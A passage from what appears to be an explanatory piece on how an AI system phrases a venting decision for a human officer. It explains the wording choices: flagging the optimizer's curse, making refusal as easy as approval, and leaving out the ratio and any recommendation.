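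| "This plan looked best out of 100. It may expose more people than expected, so check who is downwind." | The optimizer's curse makes the harm more likely to be too low than too high, and the officer can do something about it. |
| "You can vent, refuse or inspect first. The system will not vent without your approval." | Refusing and waiting are as easy to choose as venting, and silence doesn't count as consent. |

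The request leaves out the expected ratio of 8.3 because an officer could take that single figure as a verdict. Officers who want the ratio should be able to ask for it. The request contains no recommendation because a single sentence of advice had a large effect in the footbridge experiment.

An officer could read all of this in about a minute. If the officer had only seconds to decide, the AI should report only the worker's death, the 0.8% and the thousand people at risk.
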